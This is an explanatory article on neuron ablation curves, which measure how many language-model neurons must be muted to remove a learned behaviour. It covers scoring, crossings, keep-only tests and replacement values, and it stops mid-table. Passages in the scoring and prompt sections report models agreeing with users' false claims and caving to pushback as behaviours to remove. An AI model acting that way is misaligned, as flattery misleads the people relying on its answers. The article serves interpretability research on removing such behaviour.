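# Neuron ablation curves: how many neurons must be muted to remove a learned behaviour from a language model

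## Neurons, learned behaviours and the question the curve answers

A neuron ablation curve shows how strongly a language model still displays a behaviour as researchers mute its neurons one after another in ranked order. Muting, or ablating, a neuron means overwriting its value while the model runs, most often with zero. The horizontal axis shows the number of muted neurons, and the vertical axis shows a score for the behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them, use these curves to find out whether a behaviour depends on a few neurons or many.

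### From text to neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the transformer uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To produce an answer longer than one token, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model has a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each token position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of how this vector changes. It starts as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers for the token at that position. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, followed by the output of an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added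 so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Whether "The secretaries near the car" should be followed by "have" or "has" depends on "secretaries", three positions before "car". Attention blocks carry that information forward to the position of "car". The MLP block works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, giving each token a raw score called a logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "have" exceeds the logit for "has" by 2, then "have" is about 7.4 times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4).

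The neurons are in the MLP blocks. Write x for the residual stream at one position, after a rescaling step that keeps its size in bounds. A block with n neurons computes n numbers from x, the activations h₁ to hₙ, and its output m is

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

Each wᵢ, the neuron's write vector, has the same dimension as the residual stream and is fixed after training. Only the activation hᵢ depends on the input. Muting neuron i by setting hᵢ to zero removes hᵢwᵢ from the sum and leaves the rest of that block unchanged, but every later layer then computes on a changed residual stream.

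In older models such as GPT-2 the activation is hᵢ = φ(aᵢ · x + bᵢ), where aᵢ and bᵢ are learned weights and φ is a function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to about zero. Most current models use a gated form instead:

hᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here gᵢ and uᵢ are learned weights. The first factor is the gate. When gᵢ · x is strongly negative, the gate is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing, whatever the second factor is. When the gate is open, the second factor can have either sign, so the same neuron can push the residual stream along wᵢ or against it. Researchers call these the neuron's positive and negative poles, and the two may have quite different functions.

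Even small models have many neurons. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. OpenCoder, a gated model for program code, has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons each, or 147,456 in all, according to *Representational drift in a code model* (2026). Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model in Arora and colleagues' main experiments, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, a total of 458,752.

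### What counts as a learned behaviour, and what the count means

A learned behaviour is a pattern in a model's output that the model acquired in training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. It picks up skills such as making verbs agree with their subjects or completing "The capital of Texas is" because they help with prediction. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training that uses chosen examples or rewards, and it changes how the model answers people. It can give the model a habit of agreeing with users' false claims.

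The line between the two is blurry. People on the internet often agree with false statements, so pretraining may well teach a model to flatter, and fine-tuning may only make it do so more often. The distinction is still useful because, for a behaviour that fine-tuning added, researchers can often measure the model's score before fine-tuning and use it as the level at which the behaviour counts as removed. Subject–verb agreement has no comparable baseline, because the only earlier model without it can't write sentences at all.

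The removal curve shows how many neurons must be muted, in ranked order, to make the behaviour disappear. It plots S(k), the behaviour score with the k top-ranked neurons muted, against k. The removal count is the smallest k at which S(k) falls below a threshold the researcher has stated.

That count is only an upper bound on the size of the smallest set of neurons whose removal would have the same effect. Another ranking might find a smaller set, and nobody can check every set, because OpenCoder's neurons can be combined into about 10³⁵⁹ different sets of 100. A small count shows that removing a few neurons is enough to lower the score, and researchers can then examine those neurons one at a time. A large count is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be spread over much of the network or the ranking may have been poor.

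In the discussion under the LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall*, its author reported that intervening on about five neurons in late layers was sometimes enough to flip a decision, and that larger sets were needed mostly when a behaviour was more distributed. Flipping a decision this way doesn't show that the five neurons contain the whole behaviour, because they may be a bottleneck that the rest of the computation has to pass through.

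### The dispute over neurons as units

All of this takes for granted that a neuron is a sensible thing to count, and for several years most interpretability researchers doubted it.

A neuron that stands for one concept is easy to understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a neuron for "blue": its activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing it by hand shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two such neurons from the image classifier ResNet50, one highly active on pictures of lipstick and of wild boars, the other on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still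 lists polysemanticity as a primary bottleneck in reverse-engineering neural networks.

The favoured explanation has been superposition. On this account, a model has use for more concepts than it has neurons, so training stores each concept as a direction, a pattern over many neurons, and lets the directions overlap a little. Concepts that rarely occur together then seldom interfere. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that if there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to carry several. But a neuron that looks mixed isn't proof of superposition, since it could look that way for other reasons. The standard remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned dictionary.

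Another objection comes from linear algebra. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves the outputs the same but gives each coordinate a different mixture of features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity as a consequence of this freedom. The argument has much less force for MLP neurons, because φ or the gate acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change what the block computes. According to the same paper, this makes meaning align somewhat with single neurons but does not eliminate neurons with mixed meanings.

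The objection is slightly too strong even for the residual stream. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 627 sentences through pairs of models and matched each coordinate in one model to the best-correlated coordinate in the other. They then rotated the coordinates at random and matched them again. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs. The best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than either. Training seems to favour the native axes a little, even where no element-wise function singles them out. The study didn't test MLP neurons, so it bears on the dispute only indirectly.

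Arora and colleagues did test them. They took subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and scored it as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. On 300 pairs of sentences they estimated how much each neuron contributed to that difference, and they used 40 other pairs for the evaluation. They kept the top k neurons and replaced the rest with their average activations, to see whether those k were enough. They also did the reverse, replacing the top k and keeping the rest, to see whether the behaviour went away. Around 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both, which is about as compact as what sparse autoencoder features achieve. (They count the same neuron at two token positions as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.)

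Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because these used the coordinates of the block's output m, which has no privileged axes, instead of the activations h. Switching to h made the sets about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap.

A second experiment, on the chat version of the same model, used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, the method found 257 neurons with high estimated contributions. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead, but intervening on another group didn't change the top answer. Across 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state for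 most of them. This experiment is weaker evidence than the agreement result because the researchers picked the neurons by hand.

The agreement result is fairly narrow, since it covers only sentences from four templates and a skill learned in pretraining. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably comprehensive set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The idea that neurons specialise has some theoretical support. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) shows that when the training data fall into clusters, many neurons in an ordinary MLP each come to serve a single cluster, even though nothing in the design forces them to. It is unclear whether text is clustered enough for this result to apply.

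Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in an essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to build the older view. Its standard example, according to a news report on the essay (IBTimes UK, 2026), was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that fired for both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now says that this neuron detects a V shape. It also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes reduce its activation. He thinks most apparent mixing has a similar origin, which he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones. One neuron in a language model first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

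In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, with 2 to 4% not yet understood. His 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay in his newsletter thezvi, warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly. A closer comparison is with newer results on GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The bigger uncertainty is how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from a looser standard for what counts as one meaning.

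Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A reader could, for instance, count "iy" and "do it yourself" as one concept with a history or as two concepts. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects could play a quite different part when it fires together with some other neuron. This concern would apply even if the labels were right.

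A neuron can be muted whatever it means, and the removal count depends on how concentrated the effects on the behaviour are, which Arora and colleagues measured. The count could therefore be large even if every neuron were readable. Cammarata describes large models as having very narrow neurons, such as one for the righteous feeling when a bargain purchase turns out better than the expensive alternative, and he expects a broad notion like deception to break up into finer parts. If so, flattery might involve hundreds of neurons, each with a clear meaning. A behaviour could also depend mainly on one neuron with no single clear meaning, such as one that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. The argument about meaning does matter for side effects, because muting a neuron with several unrelated functions disrupts all of them.

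## Scoring the behaviour and drawing the removal curve

To define a removal curve, a researcher first chooses a candidate pool P, the set of neurons they are willing to mute. It might be every MLP neuron in the model or just those in one layer. A ranking r orders the neurons in P, and S_k is the set of the first k. B(k), written S(k) in the previous section, is the behaviour score with S_k muted. The removal curve plots B(k) against k, starting from the untouched model's score, B(0).

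Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that's right. The score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", and the model agrees with the user as long as it is above 0. In the untouched model the score is 3.0, which makes "Yes" about 20 times as probable as "No". The pool has six neurons, which contribute +2.0, −1.5, +1.2, +0.9, −0.6 and +0.5 to the score, and the rest of the model adds 0.5. The two with negative contributions are suppressor neurons, so muting them raises the score. This example assumes that the contributions add up exactly, which is only approximately true in a real model because later layers respond to the output of earlier ones.

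Raw scores are hard to compare between models, so it helps to rescale them. Retention is the share of the behaviour that is left:

R(k) = (B(k) − floor) / (B(0) − floor)

The floor is the score that counts as no behaviour at all. Here is the example with the neurons muted in order of magnitude, and with two possible floors:

| k | Contribution of the neuron just muted | Margin B(k) | R(k), floor 0 | R(k), floor 0.5 |
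|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | +2.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 3 | +1.2 | 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 4 | +0.9 | 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| 5 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 6 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The second floor, 0.5, is the margin with the whole pool muted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, uses a formula of the same form, with the score after ablating every component as the floor. This is a sensible choice for comparing methods, but it forces retention to zero at the end of the curve, even though the model in the example still agrees there that Sydney is the capital. The score before fine-tuning, if available, is usually a better floor. If the sign of the margin decides the answer, zero is a better floor.

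### Removal count and area

The removal count at a threshold t is the smallest k at which R(k) is below t. This definition can be misleading when the curve goes up as well as down, as it does in the example. At a threshold of one half (with the floor at 0), the first crossing is at k = 1, since muting the strongest neuron cuts the margin from 3.0 to 1.0. Muting the next neuron brings the margin back to 2.5. The lasting crossing is the smallest k at which the score is below the threshold and stays below it at every larger k tested. In the example, it is at k = 3. At a threshold of 0.2, the first crossing is at k = 4 and the lasting one at k = 6. If the threshold is the point where the model stops agreeing, the curve never crosses it.

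Both numbers are worth reporting. A first crossing at 1 is evidence that muting this one neuron removes most of the model's margin, but it doesn't show that the behaviour will stay removed when a few more neurons are muted. If the two crossings are far apart, the ranking has probably mixed suppressor neurons in with the supporting ones.

The area under the curve doesn't depend on a threshold. For tested values 0 = k₀ < k₁ < … < kₘ = K, the trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and gives

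A = (1/K) × Σ (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ) × (R(kᵢ) + R(kᵢ₊₁)) / 2

This is the average retention between no muting and K neurons. In the example it is 0.44.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, used such an area to score small networks that learn to add modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. Grokking is when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and rather suddenly, gets new ones right. Their score, called deletion tolerance, is the normalised area under the curve of test accuracy as the deleted share of a 256-neuron layer goes from 0 to 0.8. They compared ordinary training, which left about a third of those neurons nearly unused, with a variant that gave every neuron an equally large learning signal. The variant spread the computation over almost the whole layer.

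When neurons were deleted at random, the ordinary network had a tolerance of 0.674 and the spread-out one 0.770. Deleting the neurons with the largest outgoing weights first lowered these figures to 0.332 and 0.581. Changing only the order of deletion roughly halved the ordinary network's tolerance, so an area, like a removal count, depends on both the network and the ranking.

They also ran a greedy search, which at each step deleted the neuron whose loss hurt accuracy most. Accuracy fell below 0.5 after 23 deletions in the ordinary network and 61 in the other. As far as the researchers could tell from their checks, both networks added in the same way, so the count depended on how training had distributed the computation across neurons. These networks have two hidden layers and do only arithmetic, so whether the same holds for behaviours in large language models is an open question.

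The area under the curve does not always show whether the behaviour was removed. A curve that immediately drops to 0.5 and stays there has an area of about 0.5, and so does a curve that stays at 1 until halfway and then drops to 0. The behaviour is gone only in the second case, so a researcher interested in removal also needs the count.

### Rates and logit differences

The score in the example is a difference of logits. The other common choice is a rate, the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears. For the Sydney prompt alone, the rate is 100% at every k because the margin never reaches 0, so the rate does not show the margin's fall to 0.4 or its rebound to 1.0.

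The rate can also mislead when there are many prompts. Suppose the prompts start with margins between 2.8 and 3.2, and each muted neuron lowers every margin by 0.1. The rate stays at 100% for the first 27 neurons and reaches 0% at the 32nd. Someone looking only at the rate would conclude that the behaviour depends on about five neurons near the end of the ranking, even though all 32 lowered the margins equally.

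Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, compute a logit score for any choice the model makes with its first word. They average the logits of a few words that begin one kind of answer, do the same for the other kind, and subtract. For agreement with a false premise, each set is a single word, "No" or "Yes". The sign of the difference predicts which kind of answer the model will give. They report checking this prediction for only one behaviour, where it matched what the model went on to write on 94 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model family.

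Mueller and colleagues also use a logit difference, though they concede that no metric is perfect. An average margin can cross zero too early. If half the prompts have a margin of +1 and the other half −3, the mean is −1, but the model still flatters the user on half the prompts. The first word may also be a poor guide when the behaviour develops over a longer exchange. It makes sense to use the margin to see what each neuron contributes, and the rate, measured on full answers, to decide whether the behaviour has gone.

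### Prompts and step sizes

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, on 30 questions where the user pushes back over several turns. The model gave in on 11 of them (36.7%), but on none once 20 neurons were muted.

The true rate could still be several percent after a score of 0 out of 30. If the model still gave in on a share p of all such questions, it would hold firm on all 30 with probability (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. The data therefore rule out a rate much above 10%, but a rate of 5% would produce 0 out of 30 about one time in five. The upper 95% bound after n prompts without a single case is roughly 3/n, so getting it down to 1% takes about 300 prompts. The drop itself is still clear, because 11 out of 30 is compatible with true rates from about 22% to 55%, well above those compatible with 0 out of 30.

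The usual error bar for a rate p̂ is calculated from √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is zero when p̂ = 0, as if the researcher were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one for small samples. For 0 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 11%, slightly wider than the 9.5% above because it allows for error in both directions. A bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the observed answers, also has zero width in this case, since resampling thirty zeros gives only zeros. In the comparisons in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time with 30 yes-or-no answers, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals.

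Small samples are a particular problem for the first crossing. A researcher who tests many values of k and reports the first one with a low score is partly selecting for chance variation. The lasting crossing is less affected, because a single low score isn't enough to establish it.

Testing every k is rarely practical. For all the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, a full curve on 300 prompts would take nearly 138 million runs. The usual solution is to space the values roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Mueller and colleagues use ten sizes, from 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% up to 50% and 100% of the model's connections. In Llama, 0.1% of the MLP neurons is 459, which is too large a first point to show how muting removes a behaviour that depends on twenty. A grid of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on up to 200,000 needs only 17 points.

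A coarse grid can hide changes in the curve, though. Someone who tested the Sydney example only at k = 0, 2, 4 and 6 would see margins of 3.0, 2.5, 0.4 and 0.5, a nearly smooth decline. Both rebounds would be missing, and the first crossing of the halfway line would seem to be at 4 instead of 1. Filling in the values around an apparent crossing takes little extra compute. Spacing also affects the area under the curve. On a linear axis, the stretch from 50% to 100% of the pool takes up half the width, and the first few hundred neurons of Llama add very little to the area. An area is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports K and the scale of the axis.

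The prompts used to draw the curve should be different from those used to rank the neurons. With hundreds of thousands of candidates, some neurons will look important on any small set of prompts by chance, and testing on the same prompts would count those chance results as real effects. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, chose neurons on 1,000 prompts per task and measured the damage on 200 others. Their results suggest that the risk is serious. They listed the top-scoring 10% of neurons for each prompt, and the neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's lists typically made up only about 4% of any one list. Most neurons that score highly on one prompt therefore don't score highly on most others. Mueller and colleagues go further by keeping a private test set, which for one task contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. They also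 set aside validation prompts for tuning a method's settings, since tuning on the test prompts would fit the result to them too.

### Keeping only the selected neurons

In the keep-only test, the reverse of the removal test, the researcher mutes every neuron in a stated set except the selected ones. Arora and colleagues ran both tests for subject–verb agreement, and about 200 neurons did well on both. The two tests often identify different neurons, though.

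Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran both on a model they had built to be easy to take apart. It has five layers of 8,192 MLP neurons, only 8 of which can be active per layer at any position, and its training data were short children's stories. For each prompt they took the probability P of the expected next word and computed two ratios:

F = P(only the selected neurons active) / P(full model)

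C = P(selected neurons muted) / P(full model)

A perfect set of neurons would have a faithfulness (F) of 1 and a completeness (C) of 0. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons gave F = 0.96 for "eat", and muting those 11 left "eat" with about a fifth of its probability. Across 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough for F to reach 0.95, though one prompt fell short even with 50.

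For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough for the model to predict "mirror" almost as confidently as before. But muting those three left 90% of the original probability, and muting 20 left 62%. For "The baby dropped her toy and started to", muting three neurons cut the probability of "cry" by more than four fifths, while reproducing the prediction took 15.

*Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) explains both cases by comparing a sufficient set to a path through the network from input to output, and a necessary set to a cut across the network. If several parallel paths lead to "mirror", any one of them is enough to produce it, and blocking one changes little. If everything runs through a single long path, blocking one step removes the behaviour, but reproducing it takes every step. A keep-only count can therefore be higher or lower than the removal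 count, and can't be used in its place.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1. With 20 neurons kept, F for "chase" was 1.11, so the model predicted the word more confidently with nearly all its neurons switched off. On balance, the other neurons had been reducing its confidence. The same happens in the Sydney example, where keeping the four largest neurons gives 0.5 + 2.0 − 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.1, slightly more than the full model's 3.0. Mueller and colleagues deal with this by computing two areas. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards finding the parts that help. The area between the curve and the line at 1 penalises a set for going above 1 as well as for falling below it.

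The figure of 12 is a count for one prediction, because Korznikov and colleagues searched for each set on the same prompt they tested it on. A behaviour that shows up across thousands of prompts could need many more. The model's design also makes small sets more likely.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small set in an ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B. Six neurons in six different layers make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers used KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, to measure how far muting shifted the next-word probabilities. Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", muting the six gave a median of 4.99. They also muted the other neurons in those layers, 86,006 in total, and kept only the six and four more that are important on a large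 share of all prompts. This gave only 0.053.

This keep-only test covered just those six layers, and the rest of the model ran normally. The test would be trivial if those layers didn't matter for the prediction, so Shilov and colleagues also muted the six neurons and everything else in those layers except the four. The divergence was 3.15, so the layers do matter.

The six neurons partly duplicate each other. On 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers already muted, also muting any one of the six left the average divergence almost unchanged, at 0.06 to 0.07. Muting one particular pair raised it to 0.65, and muting a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20. Ranking neurons by the effect of muting each one alone would therefore miss all six. By contrast, in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, muting a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

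Keep-only scores are also highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports how often such a score ranks the worse of two candidate circuits higher, judged by performance on held-out prompts. For one search method, this happened in 24% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts and in 46% when they were averages, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

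### Efficacy and specificity

Li and colleagues define behaviour removal by two aims, efficacy and specificity. They treat a behaviour as a distribution of texts that the model predicts well, meaning with low loss. Efficacy means that the edited model has high loss on the unwanted behaviour's distribution, and specificity means that its loss is no higher than before on any distribution that doesn't overlap with it.

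*Circuit Breaking: Removing Model Behaviors with Targeted Ablation* tried to remove toxic text from GPT-2 Small's output. It cut connections between attention heads and MLP blocks instead of muting neurons, but the same scoring works for both. To measure efficacy, it took the prompts on which the original model wrote the most toxic continuations and used a classifier to rate the edited model's continuations from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Cutting 12 of 11,611 connections lowered the average from 0.944 to 0.567. To measure specificity, it compared the loss on ordinary web text, which rose only from 4.26 to 4.28. It also measured the loss on ordinary text that followed a toxic passage, because a model edited to do badly on toxic text could easily do badly on what comes next. That loss hardly changed either.

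A much cruder method would have scored best on efficacy alone. Training the model to predict toxic text badly lowered the toxicity score to 0.013, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text to 15.3, which is worse than the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give. The toxicity score fell because the model no longer wrote coherent text.

A removal curve has the same weakness, since B(k) falls whether muting removes the behaviour or wrecks the model. To tell these apart, researchers can add a second curve to the same axis, for loss on ordinary text or accuracy on unrelated tasks, and read the removal count only where that curve remains flat. The choice of unrelated tasks still matters. When Liu and colleagues muted 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, the model stopped giving in to pushback but also became worse at correcting false claims in a single exchange.

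## What to put in place of a muted neuron's activation

In the Sydney example, muting a neuron subtracted its contribution from the score. In a real model, later layers always receive some number from the neuron, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value, whether zero or another number.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can damage a model's output. Deletion is the loss of the information the original value carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the effect of the new value itself, which may make later layers treat the prompt as a different one, or may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. A removal curve should measure deletion. Replacing the activation with any constant removes all of the information it carried about the prompt, so the choice of constant affects only the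 amount of spoofing.

Here are the main options, where h(p) is the neuron's activation on prompt p and D is a reference set of prompts:

| Method | Replacement for h(p) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of h over D |
| Peak | y + ε/2, where y to y + ε is the fullest bin in a histogram of h over D |
| Optimal | the constant a that gives the lowest expected loss over D |
| Resampling | h(p′), for a prompt p′ drawn at random from D |
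| Partial damping | α h(p) + (1 − α) a, for some constant a and α between 0 and 1 |
| Range-based | 0 if h(p) lies between μ − τσ and μ + τσ, otherwise h(p) |

### Constant values

Zero is a reasonable choice for a neuron that is inactive on most text. But zero is not inherently neutral, as Li and Subramani point out, and some neurons are rarely inactive. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small whose activations cluster around 0.3, with a smaller cluster above 1.5. Its activation is more than 0.1 away from zero on 71% of tokens. Zeroing this neuron removes the high values, presumably as intended, but also shifts the residual stream by about 0.3 times the neuron's write vector on ordinary tokens. These shifts can add up if a researcher mutes hundreds of such neurons.

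Using the mean avoids this shift on average, but the mean depends on the reference set. Miller and colleagues note that mean ablation deletes what varies across that set and keeps what is constant. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 whenever the user makes a false claim and 0 otherwise. If the reference set contains only false claims, the mean is 2.0 and muting the neuron on a false claim changes nothing, even if this neuron causes all the flattery. If the set is half false claims and half neutral prompts, the mean is 1.0, and if it contains only neutral prompts, the mean is 0. A removal curve can therefore be flat just because the researcher averaged over the wrong prompts.

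The mean can also be unrealistic. *GKnow* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, warns that both zero and mean ablation can give later layers an input that never occurred in training. Even if each neuron's mean is an ordinary value for that neuron, the means together may form an unusual combination.

Peak ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, suggest that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that the peak of its activation histogram is a good estimate of this default. They muted random neurons in attention blocks, so their results may not carry over to MLP neurons. With half of these neurons muted, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros.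 Because the neurons were random and every replacement was a constant, the three-point gap between peak and zero is a rough measure of spoofing, and it is small compared with the drop of at least 8.8 points under all three methods. Peak values didn't always do best. With 90% of the neurons muted in RoBERTa, an older model that fills in blanks, accuracy was 6.4% with peak values and 11.2% with zeros.

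Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, searches for the least harmful constant:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(p; h = a), M(p))]

The optimal constant is the one that minimises the expected value of L, which measures how far the muted model's output is from the full model's. Gradient descent searches for it, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss, so any extra loss under zero or mean ablation must come from spoofing. When GPT-2 Small had to name the person who receives something, the optimal constant caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation for the median component. On this measure, spoofing accounted for about nine tenths of the loss from zeroing a typical component. These components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, though, and the gap may be smaller for single neurons.

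Optimal ablation is poorly suited to removal curves. If every prompt in D shows the behaviour, the constant that best reproduces the full model's output may leave the behaviour permanently switched on. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the best constant for one neuron depends on which others the researcher has muted, so every k needs a new search.

### Resampling, damping and ranges

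Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another prompt, so the value is realistic. If all the muted neurons get their values from the same prompt, the combination is realistic too, though it can still be inconsistent with the activations of the unmuted neurons. The new values also carry information about the other prompt. If a flattery prompt receives its values from another flattery prompt, little changes, so results vary with the prompt drawn. Using a matched neutral prompt, such as the same question without the user's false claim, avoids much of this. Matched prompts take work to construct, however, and for some behaviours there may be no obvious match.

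Partial damping with a = 0 and α = 0.5 passes half of a neuron's usual activation to later layers. This disturbs the model less than muting does, but the neuron still conveys information about the prompt, so a count of damped neurons isn't comparable to a count of muted ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2022) shift activations instead of zeroing them, which raises the same issue.

Range-based muting is meant for neurons with several functions. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that a neuron's activations on texts about one concept form a roughly bell-shaped cluster, and that the clusters for different concepts often overlap only a little. Their method, NeuronLens, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations on texts about the target concept, and mutes the neuron only when its activation is within τ = 2.5 standard deviations of μ. If μ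 is 2.0 and σ is 0.4, the range is 1.0 to 3.0. A second concept with a mean of 3.5 and the same spread has only about 11% of its activations in that range, so the neuron still works mostly as usual on texts about that concept. If the second concept's mean is 2.5, about 89% of its activations are in the range, and the method hardly differs from full muting for that concept.

Haider and colleagues compared full and range-based muting by trying to make classifiers fail on one category and still recognise the others. Their neurons are coordinates of a layer's output, not MLP neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, they muted 30% of the coordinates in the second-to-last layer. On news topics, both methods cut accuracy on the target topic by about 93 points, but full muting also cut accuracy on the other topics by 66 points, and range-based muting by 48. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the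 model predicts it, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 with full muting and to 8.0 with ranges. The ranges clearly help, but a 48-point loss is still very large. In GPT-2, fine-tuned to sort articles into 14 categories, using ranges reduced the accuracy loss on the other categories from 15 points to 1.5 and hardly changed the effect on the target.

### The dose axis

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on one scale. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite class that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. For such a neuron, let m be the midpoint between its activation on the prompt, h(p), and on the partner, h(p′), and let Δ = h(p′) − h(p). Replacing the activation with v then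 gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is +1 if v is the clean value h(p), 0 if v is the midpoint (which favours neither class), and −1 if v is the partner's value. A dose below −1 moves the activation past the partner's value in the direction of the opposite class, and a dose above +1 strengthens the original signal.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 3.0 and 1.0 on the true and false statements of one pair, and 1.2 and 0.8 on those of another. The mean of all four is 1.5.

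| Prompt | Clean value | Partner's value | λ with v = 0 | λ with v = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, true | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Pair 1, false | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Pair 2, true | 1.2 | 0.8 | −5.0 | +2.5 |
| Pair 2, false | 0.8 | 1.2 | +5.0 | −2.5 |

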